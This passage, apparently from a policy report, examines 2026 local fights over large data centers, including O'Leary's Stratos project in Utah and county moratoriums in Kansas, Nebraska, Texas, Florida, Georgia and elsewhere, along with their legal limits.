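O'Leary first tried to discredit the protesters by claiming that organizers had paid and bussed in more than 90 percent of them, and by suggesting that China was behind it. Fortune noted that he offered no evidence and that the Salt Lake Tribune's reporting disputed the claim. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) described him as a prominent advocate of the theory that China funds data center opponents, and pointed out that many of the wealthy people promoting it have AI investments.

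Many residents used the state's water-rights process to oppose the transfer from the ranch, paying a $15 fee to file a comment, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The protests led to the withdrawal of two water permits, as the Miami Herald's *Kevin O'Leary faces backlash over AI mega-project* reported.

State politicians then pressed for changes. Around the end of May, Governor Spencer Cox issued an order on data centers that did not mention Stratos by name (The New Republic, *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI*). Senate President Stuart Adams, who chaired MIDA's board, wanted the project to shrink by three-quarters. In early June, O'Leary agreed to remove 20,000 acres, or about half (Harris, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says he'll shrink the Box Elder data center*). O'Leary said he had "screwed up" the rollout and should have addressed environmental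 concerns from the beginning (East Idaho News, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary admits he 'screwed up' initial rollout of Box Elder County*).

Halving the land may not halve the project's capacity, which KSL still reported in October could eventually reach 9 GW. The 1.5 GW limit on the first phase of power generation is probably the more useful concession. Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, attributed that limit to feedback from Cox.

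Opponents also tried to put the commissioners' two resolutions to a public vote. The county rejected the petitions, so a group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum appealed to a state judge. Banta (2026), in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*, explained that the case depends on two questions:

- Were the commissioners' decisions "administrative"? Utah voters can hold a referendum on a legislative act, such as a new law or policy, but not on an administrative one, which applies existing law to a particular case.
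- Is the county's approval "irrevocable" under the law that governs MIDA? If it is, a vote against the project might come too late to have any effect.

In August, the county and O'Leary asked the judge to dismiss the case (Winslow, 2026, *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*). The case was still pending on October 1, too late for a question on the November ballot. The nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents had filed a separate suit in June, arguing that MIDA and the county violated residents' rights in approving the plan (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*). A third suit was also pending.

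Palandjian told KSL that the project was "not on hold" but gave no timeline. The company was preparing a revised water-rights application and working on engineering, environmental and economic studies.

### Reason's argument about the backlash

On May 7, three days after the commission's vote, the libertarian magazine Reason used Stratos as an example in a wider argument about opposition to data centers. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) makes five main claims:

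1. Data centers are about as low-impact as a land use can be. They cause little noise or pollution, add little traffic because they employ few people, and use about as much water as an office building.
2. Although they use a huge amount of electricity, there is little evidence that they have raised bills nationwide. A Congressional Research Service report found that data centers had contributed to higher prices in the mid-Atlantic states but lowered costs in North Dakota.
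3. Stratos would affect its neighbors even less than most, because it would generate its own power and buy existing water rights. It would not increase overall water use.
4. Landowners have property rights, which a growing number of local officials are abandoning to side with angry residents.
5. People accept that homes and shops have to go somewhere, but they do not see why data centers do. Some critics, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, oppose them precisely because they help to develop AI.

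Reason concludes that the backlash combines ordinary "not in my backyard" feeling with fear of technology and will get worse, and that reasonable arguments will not persuade many opponents. It reports that Heatmap News counted 20 projects canceled after local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, double the previous record. It also acknowledges that cancellations are rising partly because companies are proposing so many data centers.

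The measures passed in New Jersey, Ohio and elsewhere over the following months show that the forecast was right. The explanation is less convincing because it assumes most of the objections are mistaken.

### The replies, and the Great Salt Lake

Stratos is a poor example of a low-pollution land use. Reason counts the on-site gas plant in the project's favor because it would protect other customers' bills, but the plant would also pollute. An efficient gas plant emits around 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 1.5 GW running all year would emit about 5 million tons, and 9 GW would emit more than 30 million if all of it came from gas. Palandjian says the project will add other sources over time. Residents were also worried about local air quality.

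The argument about bills is stronger. A large customer lowers other people's bills by helping to pay for a utility's fixed costs. The best case for data centers is probably Ellendale, North Dakota. KSL's *Is a data center vibe shift upon us?* reported that the average household there could expect to save $250 in winter, and Josh Smith of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, said Utah should learn from it. But if Stratos made all its own power, it would contribute nothing toward a utility's fixed costs, so Box Elder's households should expect neither Ellendale's savings nor the mid-Atlantic's increases.

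Tech Policy Press' *The Public Is Getting Fed Up With Data Centers*, which appeared two months before Reason's article, argues that communities are resisting "material harms, with few benefits in return". Its author had co-written a report on data centers' local effects. The first harm it lists is higher electricity prices, since utilities pass on the cost of grid upgrades and often give data centers secret discounts. This is a strong reply to Reason in general, but it does not apply well to Stratos, for the same reason as before.

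Both sides have a point about water. Palandjian said the project at full size would consume an average of less than 900,000 gallons a day after recycling. That is many times what an office building uses, but only about 1,000 acre-feet a year, enough to irrigate perhaps 300 acres of alfalfa. The Great Salt Lake has no outlet, so its level depends on inflow and evaporation, and it fell to a record low in 2022. Researchers generally think restoring it would take hundreds of thousands of extra acre-feet a year. Stratos alone would make little difference to the lake's recovery, even if all the water it used would otherwise have reached the lake.

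Still, Reason is too quick to say that buying existing rights leaves total water use unchanged. Some of the water a rancher spreads on a field soaks into the ground or runs back to a stream, while a data center that cools by evaporation returns very little. A rancher may also leave part of a right unused in some years, but a data center runs every day. The transfer leaves total use unchanged only if the state limits the new owner to what the ranch consumed. The state's review is meant to determine that amount, and residents who paid $15 to comment were taking part in the ordinary process.

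The weakest part of Reason's argument is the claim that opponents fear technology. Val Thomas, who started the Socorro petition, said she was "not against technology" and wanted "somebody who actually knows what they're doing". Graduates of New Mexico Tech, a science and engineering school, are also unlikely to fear technology, and their alumni association called for an end to the talks with Green Data, complaining that there were no engineering or feasibility studies. Several of O'Leary's changes, such as the limit on the first phase and the water figure, respond directly to complaints that Reason thought reasonable arguments could not settle. By October, KSL reported that much of the public debate had died down.

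Other opponents would probably reject any version of the project, even one with a better cooling system. *The illusion and truth of the Box Elder Stratos data center* (Nelson, 2026) called it "a ruthless land and utility grab".

### Facts, and who should decide

Studies could answer, or at least narrow, three factual questions: how much water Stratos would take from the basin, how it would affect air quality, and whether Bak's machines can draw enough water from desert air to supply a data center.

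Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same studies. Vincent thought landowners should decide what to build on their own land, while the referendum's supporters thought voters should decide on a project of this size. Nocera argued that it would be hard to find a better place for a huge data center because so few people live nearby. The small population is a good reason to expect less noise and traffic, but the lake belongs to a much larger public than the valley's neighbors. The same problem arises with MIDA, a state body that can weigh benefits for the whole state, such as military computing, against burdens that fall mostly on one county.

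### What the commissions could decide, and what they could check

Socorro's commissioners voted knowing that Green Data had never built a data center and that its partner had just pulled out. They had no engineering study, but they did not need one to justify a one-year delay. Box Elder's commissioners made a larger decision with less time, consenting to the project before its environmental and economic studies were finished and before the developer had secured its water. If the judge finds their consent irrevocable, they cannot withdraw it even if the studies turn out badly.

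New Mexico Tech had planned to work in the opposite order. Its slides for the May meeting, *Data Center Town Hall* (2026), describe a review in phases, with outside experts checking the developer's information and a chance to stop after each phase. If the university went ahead, the developer would have to comply with the agreement at each stage of construction before starting the next. This process would have taken at least months, and a developer in a hurry would probably have gone elsewhere.

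A county with few staff can do some checks itself, such as dividing Bak's 10 GW by his 10,000 acres or calling the mayor of Murphysboro. In Socorro, a reporter and residents did much of this work, and a public records request uncovered the letter of intent. A small county would have to hire specialists to study groundwater in Hansel Valley or the emissions from a 1.5 GW gas plant, ideally at the developer's expense.

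Jackson's condition, that a similar facility already has an operating record, is easier to apply and harder for a developer to avoid through argument. But no developer can meet it with the first project of a new kind, however good the design.

Utah has a weaker version of the same idea. The state's new law on data center water use will require O'Leary Digital to report its withdrawals every year, and Palandjian said anyone would be able to compare them with the company's promises. But the first figures will come only after the data center is running, and by then Box Elder's commissioners may have no remaining approvals they could withhold.

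## County pauses in Nebraska, Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin

Leavenworth County, Kansas, paused data centers in May 2026, before anyone had applied to build one. The pause expired in August, and the developer that had prompted it submitted its project before the commissioners passed a second pause about three weeks later. Other Kansas counties chose pauses of up to three years, and some also paused solar farms and batteries. State law limits such choices in Minnesota and Wisconsin.

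### Leavenworth County's 90 days

Cloverleaf Infrastructure wants to build a data center and power plant called Project Bluestem on about 1,100 acres of ranch land near Tonganoxie, a small city west of Kansas City. The company said the site could need up to 1.2 GW, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center* (2026). (The newspaper also calls it a "600-watt" data center, which must mean 600 MW.)

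Leavenworth County commissioners questioned Cloverleaf and state officials for nearly six hours on March 18. KSHB's *Leavenworth County commissioners pass 90-day moratorium on data centers* reported that the commissioners voted 3–2 for the moratorium on May 13. Rebecca Davis, a community organizer, said the aim was "being informed and having regulations in place".

The regulations were not in place when the time ran out. On August 5, Commissioner Mike Stieben proposed extending the pause to January 31. Three new commissioners would have joined the five-member board by then, and Stieben did not want departing members to decide on the project. The extension failed 3–2 (Linenberger, 2026, *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote*).

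The 90-day moratorium ended on August 11. The next evening, about 100 opponents filled a planning commission meeting and asked for stricter rules on noise, water and health. The commission voted 8–1 to review its draft again, according to KCUR's *To stop a massive data center from moving in* (2026). Andrew Gribble, who cast the only vote against, warned that with no rules and no moratorium in place, someone could now apply.

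The county commission had voted 4–1 that same day to reconsider a pause. A week later, it postponed the vote on the resolution because Cloverleaf had already submitted the project, according to Govly's *LV COUNTY KS 2026-08-19* (2026), a short summary of the meeting.

In early September the commissioners imposed moratoriums on new data center applications and on battery storage (Richmeier, 2026, *County imposes new data center moratorium*). The data center moratorium does not seem to have stopped Bluestem, which was still in the county's application process when more than 1,000 people came to a forum about it on September 16.

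On December 2 the commissioners adopted permanent rules that created a new zoning district for data centers, set maximum sound levels, added requirements for power plants, and required operators to plan for removing their equipment and restoring the land. *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* (Kaminski, 2026) reports that the rules do not apply retroactively, so Cloverleaf can choose whether to comply. The planning commission was due to hold a zoning hearing on the site the following week.

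The county may have had more freedom than this suggests. Under Kansas law, the right to develop anything other than single-family housing generally vests only once the project has all its permits and substantial construction is complete, and Bluestem had met neither condition. The commissioners can still refuse the project. If the owners of 20 percent of the neighboring land sign a protest petition, approval will require four of the five votes.

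### What Cloverleaf would not say

Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid the officials to reveal a project's details. The usual reasons are commercial. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company is buying, and a competitor may go after the same land or grid connection. Seattle's utility had signed such agreements, which kept the proposed sites secret.

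At the March meeting, Cloverleaf said it does not bind local officials to nondisclosure agreements, according to *Commissioner discusses data center work session*, a column in the Tonganoxie newspaper (Stieben, 2026). But its representative could not say which corporation would use the data center. Cloverleaf develops sites for other companies, so its customer may have wanted secrecy until the deal was final. Without a name, the commissioners could not check how the customer runs its other data centers.

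Stieben also complained that state legislators had known about the project but not told residents or other local leaders. So a project can surprise a county even if no county official has signed anything.

Cloverleaf paid for a study of the project's financial impact, which the commissioners reviewed in August. The study estimated gross revenue from property and sales taxes but left out what the county would spend on infrastructure and services, Govly noted.

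### Ranchers who might want to sell

Kansas farmers and ranchers disagree about data centers. The Kansas Livestock Association, which has roughly 5,600 members, debated them at its annual convention in November. Aaron Popelka, its legislative affairs director, told Kaminski that some members "see this as an opportunity to sell land and make money", while others worry about the effects on their livelihoods.

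The association tried to satisfy both groups with its resolution, which leaves ranchers free to sell but supports protections for neighboring landowners who are not part of a project, compliance with state water law, and enough money set aside to return the land to farming when a data center closes. Mark Elstos, whose family has owned land beside the Bluestem site for generations, similarly said that data centers are necessary but that he did not want to live next to one.

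State tax policy has made such sales more likely. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 98, gives large data centers a 20-year exemption from state and local sales taxes, and Cloverleaf agreed in March that the law was critical to its interest in Kansas. Stieben thinks there would have been no proposal without the law.

### Why Gardner refused a pause

The city council in Gardner, southwest of Kansas City, considered a moratorium after Beale Infrastructure had already withdrawn its proposal for a data center on 300 acres. More than 100 residents attended a council meeting about the proposal on May 4, and Beale withdrew it two days later because the city would not offer incentives, according to HPPR's *In Kansas, Gardner data center plan withdrawn by company after resident opposition* (2026).

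On June 1, Councilmember Kelly Johnson moved to adopt a six-month pause. Nobody seconded the motion, so the council never voted on it. Johnson County Post's *As data centers eye southern JoCo, push for Gardner moratorium fizzles* (2026) gives the other members' reasons:

- City staff had begun researching data centers when Beale applied and were still doing so. Kacy Deaton, the council's vice president, saw no benefit in a pause that would order the same work.
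- Deaton preferred to make a developer pay for much of the research, since the city might never get another application.
- Business owners and developers had told two members that they were worried about how the city had treated Beale. Council President Mark Baldwin said the refusal of incentives suggested that Gardner did not want "to play ball with any development".

Baldwin also thought residents had judged the project too early. "We never got to hear the pros," he said, because the city and the company never reached a development agreement. He said the city had ruled out water cooling from the start, and Beale had planned a closed-loop system cooled by air. Beale estimated the site would use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons of water a day. The higher figure is about 22 acre-feet a year, enough to irrigate roughly 20 acres of corn in the drier west of the state.

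The council's reasoning has a gap, though, because a developer could still apply under Gardner's old code while staff did research, and that code had no rules specifically for data centers. Johnson wanted a pause because she had found almost no neutral, peer-reviewed research to base new rules on.

The National League of Cities found very few places where a proposed moratorium had failed. Route Fifty named three of them, including Gardner. A proposed moratorium soon failed in neighboring Edgerton as well.

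### Edgerton's six months become ten years

On June 11, Edgerton's council rejected a six-month moratorium 3–2 without discussing it. James Oltman, the head of a local development group, had argued that a pause creates uncertainty for owners who relied on the city's existing plans, according to Johnson County Post's *Johnson County residents wanted pause on data centers* (2026). Unlike Gardner, Edgerton had an active proposal, from the Dubai company DAMAC Digital, to convert a 400,000-square-foot warehouse into an $860 million data center. The moratorium would have covered only future applications, so DAMAC could have continued even if it had passed.

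The planning commission had rejected DAMAC's site plan, but the council approved it on appeal on July 16. The day before, two residents had submitted a petition to ban data centers that draw more than 10 MW or use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. They needed 73 valid signatures and had 75. The city sued them, calling the petition deficient, and a judge dismissed the suit on September 3 under a Kansas law that protects people from being sued for taking part in public affairs.

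On November 12 the council put the ban on the ballot for a special election in March 2027, along with a ban on large battery storage systems. If voters approve the data center ban, it will last at least ten years (Gaug, 2026, *Should this small Johnson County town ban data centers?*). It would prohibit both building and operating data centers, with no exemption for existing projects. City staff do not yet know how that would affect DAMAC. Under Kansas's vesting rule, the effect may depend on how much work the company finishes before the vote.

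In June, the residents had asked for much less than a ban. A six-month pause might not have satisfied them, since it would not have affected DAMAC, but it would have given the council a chance to write rules before facing a ban it cannot amend.

### Pausing before anyone applies

Harvey County, north of Wichita, adopted a moratorium on January 13 that lasts until the end of 2028, although nobody had applied to build a data center on the land it covers. The commission voted unanimously, according to Hutch Post's *Harvey County Commission places moratorium on data center developments* (2026). Saline County also chose a three-year moratorium.

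A county that acts early avoids Leavenworth's problem, because no developer has yet spent money on a site and a pause cannot look like an attack on one company. But a pause of almost three years is harder to justify as time to write rules, since Leavenworth wrote its rules in less than seven months.

Sedgwick County, which includes Wichita, preferred short pauses. In May its commissioners voted unanimously to extend the county's pause by 90 days, from June 11 to September 11. KMUW (2026) reported that planning staff needed the time partly because Kansas requires 20 days' public notice before a planning commission can consider new zoning rules. Commissioner Baty called the three-year bans "a political decision, it's not a practical policy decision", according to HPPR's *Sedgwick County's data center ban continues as commissioners approve second extension* (2026).

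Water was part of the argument for a long pause. Much of western Kansas relies on the Ogallala aquifer, from which farmers have long pumped more water than rain replaces. State Senator Chase Blasi proposed a three-year ban on data centers in any county that had been in drought during the previous year, but the bill failed. Drought seems a poor trigger for such a ban because it comes and goes, while a data center may operate for decades. A project like Beale's would also use little water even in a dry year. A limit on water use, like the one in Edgerton's petition, would address the concern more directly.

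### Solar farms, batteries and cryptocurrency

Many rural counties paused several industries at once. Bommarito found these combined moratoriums in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado, and Kansas counties have passed them too. In June, Geary County approved a one-year pause on certain applications for data centers and alternative energy (Terrill, 2026, *County Commission approves moratorium on data center development*). Brown County's 18-month pause covers data centers, batteries, solar energy, chip factories and cryptocurrency (KFEQ, *Brown County Pauses Data Centers, Solar and Crypto Projects for 18 Months*).

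Including cryptocurrency mines closes a loophole, as it did in the City of Ravenna, Ohio. The other industries have less in common with data centers. Like data centers, they can take up farmland, and a county with few staff can revise its code for all of them at once. But solar farms are quiet and need hardly any water, and the main worry about batteries is fire. Bommarito notes that battery moratoriums increased sharply after a major fire at California's Moss Landing storage plant in January 2025. If sued, a county would need a reason for pausing each industry, and "large projects are coming" might not be enough.

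A combined pause can also work against one of its aims. Residents worry that data centers will strain the electricity supply, but the pause also holds up solar farms and batteries, which add to that supply or help manage it. In February, managers from two rural electric cooperatives told Marion County's commissioners that batteries and data centers could both save customers money. The commissioners still decided to go ahead with a yearlong pause, according to the Hillsboro Star-Journal's *County ignores plea, plans battery moratorium* (2026).

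A pause that covers more types of projects can annoy more people. Montgomery County, Kansas, considered halting data centers, wind farms, solar farms and battery storage together, but the proposal failed on July 20 after weeks of debate (Thompson and Garris (2026), in *Montgomery County Commission Defeats Data Center Moratorium*).

### Nebraska's public utilities

About a dozen Nebraska counties had paused data centers by July 20, when Governor Jim Pillen ended the state's tax breaks for them but urged residents not to "overreact" (Reyes (2026), in *Pillen ends data center tax breaks but urges Nebraskans not to 'overreact'*). Cass County, south of Omaha, approved a 12-month moratorium in mid-August, according to Ronen (2026), in *Cass County joins data center moratorium push*.

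In late August, the board of Lancaster County, which includes the state capital, Lincoln, was considering a 12-month pause (Stanton, 2026, *Lancaster County Considers Data Center Moratorium*). By September 15, the county had replaced the proposal with a task force to study how data centers should be developed (Adcox, 2026, *Lancaster County Data Center Task Force Replaces Proposed Moratorium*). A task force lets a county do the same research as it could during a moratorium without discouraging developers, but they can still apply while it works. Leavenworth County lost control of the timing within about a week of its pause ending.

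Nebraska is the only state where publicly owned utilities and cooperatives supply all the electricity. Voters elect the boards of its public power districts, which set their own rates, and the city of Lincoln owns its utility. Residents who fear that a data center will raise their bills can appeal to a local board, while Baltimore's residents have to persuade a state commission. But a public utility has no shareholders, so if it builds a power plant for a data center that never opens, its customers have to cover the cost unless the utility made the developer guarantee payment first.

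Nebraska also leaves groundwater largely to 23 natural resources districts, each with its own elected board. A county moratorium covers only land use, so a data center could need the cooperation of three local bodies.

### Minnesota's one-year limit

Section 462.355 of Minnesota's statutes lets a city pause development by passing an interim ordinance that prohibits a use for up to a year. The city must first have begun or authorized a study, or have held or scheduled a hearing on changing its plan or zoning. It can extend the pause only in narrow circumstances, mainly when it is waiting for another agency's approval or had no comprehensive plan, and not because it is behind schedule. A similar statute lets counties pause development for one year and renew the pause for up to one more.

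A pause in Minnesota must also meet the good-faith test from *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), in which the state's Supreme Court upheld a rural township's moratorium. The test requires the town to study the issue promptly, adopt rules without delay and not discriminate.

Leavenworth County would have done fairly well under this test. Its planners were drafting rules during the pause, and the county finished them within seven months. A single one-year pause, which Minnesota allows, would have covered the whole period and left Cloverleaf no gap in which to apply. Stieben's proposed extension would have been harder to defend, because waiting for new commissioners to take office is a political rather than a planning reason. Harvey County's pause would be too long under either Minnesota statute.

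Edgerton's facts raise the question of discrimination. In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), Minnesota's Court of Appeals struck down an interim ordinance a city had used to block a single waste facility. But in *Pawn America v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the state's Supreme Court upheld a pause on pawnshops that a city passed after one company had applied, partly because the pause covered every pawnshop. So a Minnesota city in Edgerton's position could probably have paused all data centers, including DAMAC's, if it had a real study under way. It would still have had to decide on DAMAC's application by the deadline, normally 60 days, because an interim ordinance cannot extend the deadline for applications already filed. If the city missed it, Minnesota law would automatically approve the application.

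### Wisconsin asks for an engineer's report

Wisconsin law makes a pause harder to start. Under section 66.1002 of the state's statutes, a city, village or town that wants a development moratorium must show that development would overburden public facilities or significantly threaten public health or safety. The municipality needs a written report from an engineer or, for a health threat, a public health professional. The moratorium can last 12 months, with one extension of up to six, and it stops only rezonings and divisions of land. It would still delay most hyperscale projects on farmland, which usually need a rezoning, but not projects that the zoning already allows by right.

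The report requirement resembles New Jersey's requirement for a health professional's opinion, although an overloaded water or sewer system is much easier to document than an imminent danger to health. The report requirement would be hard to meet for a town that has heard only a rumor of a project, because an engineer can't say much about a project without knowing its size and water use.

A town that opposes a project can also decline to support it. Cloverleaf dropped a project in Wisconsin because it lacked enough support from residents or the local government, KCUR reported. Opponents in Tonganoxie hope for the same result, and the three commissioners who take office in January may have the deciding votes.

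## Pauses in the South: Citrus County, Port Wentworth, Cave City and Hill County

Minnesota and Wisconsin have statutes that set out when a local government may pause development. Texas has one for cities but none for counties. Commissioners in Hill County, Texas, still paused data center development on May 12, 2026, but dropped the pause 23 days later, after a developer sued. Also on May 12, commissioners in Citrus County, Florida, told their staff to draft a pause. The city council in Cave City, Kentucky, had voted for one the night before. Port Wentworth, Georgia, does not seem to have passed one, although residents had asked for one.

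### Hill County acts against its attorney's advice

Hill County is a rural area about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. Residents were worried about a 300-acre project that Provident Data Centers had proposed in north Hillsboro, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). County Judge Shane Brassell, who presides over the commissioners court that governs the county, knew of at least eight projects. He had heard of them mostly by word of mouth, because developers do not have to tell the county their plans.

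The commissioners voted 3–2 for a pause of up to 12 months after nearly four hours of public comment, with Brassell breaking the tie. The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the pause covered data centers over 1,000 square feet, large battery storage and power plants on unincorporated land. Existing projects were exempt, so Nexus could keep building on its 2,000-acre site near Hubbard. This seems to have been the first data center moratorium by a Texas county, although Van Zandt County had paused green energy projects in February.

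The commissioners justified the pause on public health and safety grounds. They wanted time to study the effects on roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency services. But Texas counties operate under Dillon's Rule, and County Attorney David Holmes told the commissioners that he did not believe they had the authority to impose one. He added that even Texas cities can pause development for only two three-month periods.

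Holmes also cited *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), an opinion on solar farms from the Office of the Attorney General of Texas. Such opinions do not bind courts. The office was responding to Franklin County's attorney, who had advised his commissioners that they had no power to impose a solar moratorium. The office agreed with him, according to the developer that later sued Hill County.

Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more optimistic. He told the Tribune that Texas had no good test case, and that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a study plan. Those features would help the county defend against a takings claim, but they don't give it the authority to impose a pause, which the legislature never granted.

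### The developer's lawsuit

The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million and planned a 1,235 MW data center there. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company explains why even a short pause could hurt it.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was about to study large projects together in a process called Batch Zero. To stay in it, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval or did not need any. RCM had been able to attest to this because Brassell had signed a letter confirming that Hill County had no zoning and required no building permits. The moratorium let commissioners grant waivers, and RCM said a waiver amounted to a new discretionary approval. RCM could therefore not make the attestation due on July 10, and missing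 Batch Zero would delay the project by a year or more. The developer in Chatham County, North Carolina, had similarly feared losing its place in a utility's queue.

RCM also quoted what two officials said at the meeting before voting for the moratorium. Brassell said "it's illegal," and Commissioner Jim Holcomb said there was "no right way to do it" because it was against the law.

RCM's argument about the county's authority was strong, but its takings claim looks weaker. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land that the county mostly appraised at $7,100 an acre, and said the pause destroyed all the site's economic value to RCM. But land that a farmer can still use has not lost all its value, and under *Tahoe-Sierra* a court would probably have applied the *Penn Central* balancing test to a 12-month pause. Still, RCM was threatening the county with more than $100 million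 in liability.

### A checklist and a $100,000 settlement

On June 4 the commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium. Commissioner Larry Crumpton, who had voted to adopt it, said, "We tried" (The Lakelander, *County rescinds data center moratorium*, 2026).

They replaced it with a checklist that residents helped write. A developer must submit studies of water use, noise, traffic, emissions and other effects before asking the county for a tax abatement, a road agreement, a subdivision approval or any other discretionary decision. It must also put money in escrow so the county can hire its own engineers to review the studies.

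K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the county's authority for the checklist is also uncertain. The checklist applies only when a developer wants something from the county, so a company that can do without a tax abatement or a road agreement may be able to avoid much of it.

Brassell still called the moratorium a success. He told Goldenstein (2026) that some of the "less desirable" projects had left the county and that the county had learned about others. In July RCM dropped its suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether a Texas county can pause data centers.

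The question matters more as developers move outside city limits. Goldenstein reported that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be on unincorporated land, compared with 12 percent of existing ones.

### Hood County follows its attorney's advice

Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, had at least eight large projects pending and a better legal argument than Hill County. Its draft moratorium relied on a section of the Local Government Code that lets the county regulate development to protect Lake Granbury and the Brazos River as recreation areas. The draft (Hood County Commissioners Court, 2026) would have stopped the county from taking applications for data centers, factories, warehouses and other industrial projects for up to six months. It would have exempted complete applications already filed.

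Hood County commissioners rejected the proposed pause 3–2 on February 10. County attorney Matt Mills had told them that state law does not let counties pause development, according to FOX 4's *Hood County moves ahead with data center construction despite resident concerns*. Eight hours into the meeting, he showed them a letter from two Republican legislators, Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson, who had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that tried a pause.

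On February 24 the Hood County commissioners voted down a second moratorium proposal, also 3–2, and decided to ask Paxton for a formal opinion (KERA News, *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*, 2026). They were still waiting for it on August 11, when *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported on the industry's donations to his US Senate campaign.

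Developers sued Hood County twice even though it had refused to adopt a pause, once after the commissioners rejected a plan that did not explain where the water would come from, and once after they postponed a vote. In July, District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed a suit in which developers claimed that the county had automatically approved their concept plan (KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026)).

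Hood County kept the power to review projects one at a time, while Hill County paid $100,000 and ended up with a checklist that a developer may challenge. Hill could not simply have copied Hood's approach, because it does not seem to have a similar statute.

### Citrus County and Florida's two laws

In Citrus County, north of Tampa, the Deltona Corporation wanted to rezone nearly 800 acres to expand the Holder Industrial Park. The new zoning could have allowed data centers, though nobody had announced one, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*. On May 26, two weeks after asking for a draft of the measure, the county commissioners voted unanimously to freeze data center rezonings for at least a year.

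FOX 13 News' *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze* describes the measure as covering new rezoning applications. But Quarterman (2026) pointed out in *Citrus County Datacenter Moratorium, but application already in progress* that Deltona had already applied. If the freeze covers only new applications, it doesn't apply to the project that prompted it. The commissioners could still vote to refuse that rezoning.

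It is unclear how far Florida law lets counties restrict data centers. Senate Bill 484, which took effect on July 1, 2026, directs counties to regulate data centers through comprehensive planning and zoning, an official named Jouben told Hernando County's commissioners (Tampa Bay Beacons' *Hernando residents want data centers gone* (2026)). The law also makes regional water districts require large data centers to use reclaimed water where feasible, according to a report published by Putnam County (2026).

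In the meantime, Senate Bill 180, a 2025 hurricane recovery law, may limit what counties can do. It restricts local governments from tightening their development rules until October 1, 2027. This is probably why commissioners in Hillsborough County (2026), which includes Tampa, asked on August 5 for a data center moratorium that would begin only after that date or after a state law expired.

Other counties went ahead with moratoriums. Hernando adopted a 365-day moratorium on June 23, and Pasco was then drafting one (Tampa Bay Beacons, *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*, 2026). Clay and Nassau had moratoriums by July, and Palm Beach and Leon counties passed theirs later. If a developer sued under the 2025 law, a county's best defense would probably be that the newer law deals specifically with data centers. That defense is weaker for Citrus and Hernando, which voted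 before the newer law took effect.

### Port Wentworth and Georgia's long run of pauses

Port Wentworth, a small city next to Savannah, wrote rules for data centers without first adopting a moratorium. On December 15, 2025, its planning commission advised against allowing data centers. Three days later the city council voted to define them and allow them in certain zones, according to The Current GA's *Port Wentworth panel advises against data centers* (2025). Residents had wanted a moratorium. The Current GA's mid-June account of data center measures on the coast (2026) mentions no pause in the city, and the council's July 16 agenda had no item on data centers.

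The City of Port Wentworth's *07.16.2026 City Council Agenda Packet* (2026) includes a draft resolution that would have extended a February moratorium on detention centers, rather than data centers, to October 31. The draft shows how little a Georgia city needs to adopt a moratorium. In it, the council cites its general power to protect health, safety and welfare, and finds that the public interest requires a pause and that the pause is reasonable and "not unduly oppressive" to individuals. The resolution takes effect as soon as it passes.

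A Georgia town council can put a resolution on its agenda and pause applications the same night because the state Supreme Court's *Roswell* decision exempts temporary moratoriums from the published notice and public hearing that state law requires for zoning decisions. Charlotte, by contrast, had to wait two weeks for a hearing.

Repeated extensions put that shortcut at risk, because a developer could argue that a pause renewed as often as DeKalb County's is no longer temporary and that the county should have followed the full zoning procedure. The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote* reports that Bulloch County, west of Savannah, has also extended its pause and is considering a ban. Statesboro, the county's largest city, adopted limits on data centers' size, noise and utility use.

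Camden County, on the Georgia coast, adopted a data center moratorium for its unincorporated land in April 2026. In the nearby city of Kingsland, companies linked to a local businessman withdrew a rezoning request after an unusual plea from the commander of the Kings Bay submarine base (The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026)). Inland, Warner Robins passed a six-month moratorium on July 20.

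Savannah followed on August 27, after OpenAI revealed plans for a data center on the coast. Its council voted unanimously to pause data centers of 10 MW or more for 155 days, which would end the pause around the end of January 2027. The pause also stops owners from converting warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers, as a developer had tried to do in Monroe, New Jersey. The Current GA (2026) reported that Savannah had accepted a permit application for one data center of under 25,000 square feet and that a second was pending.

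### Cave City rejects rules and passes a pause

Cave City, Kentucky, depends on tourists visiting Mammoth Cave National Park. A data center developer called Discovery was interested in the city, and on April 30 the local planning board approved zoning rules for data centers. As drafted, the rules would have made data centers a permitted use, so Discovery would not have had to explain its plans at a public hearing, according to Z93 Country's *Cave City officials divided over data center moratorium decision* (2026).

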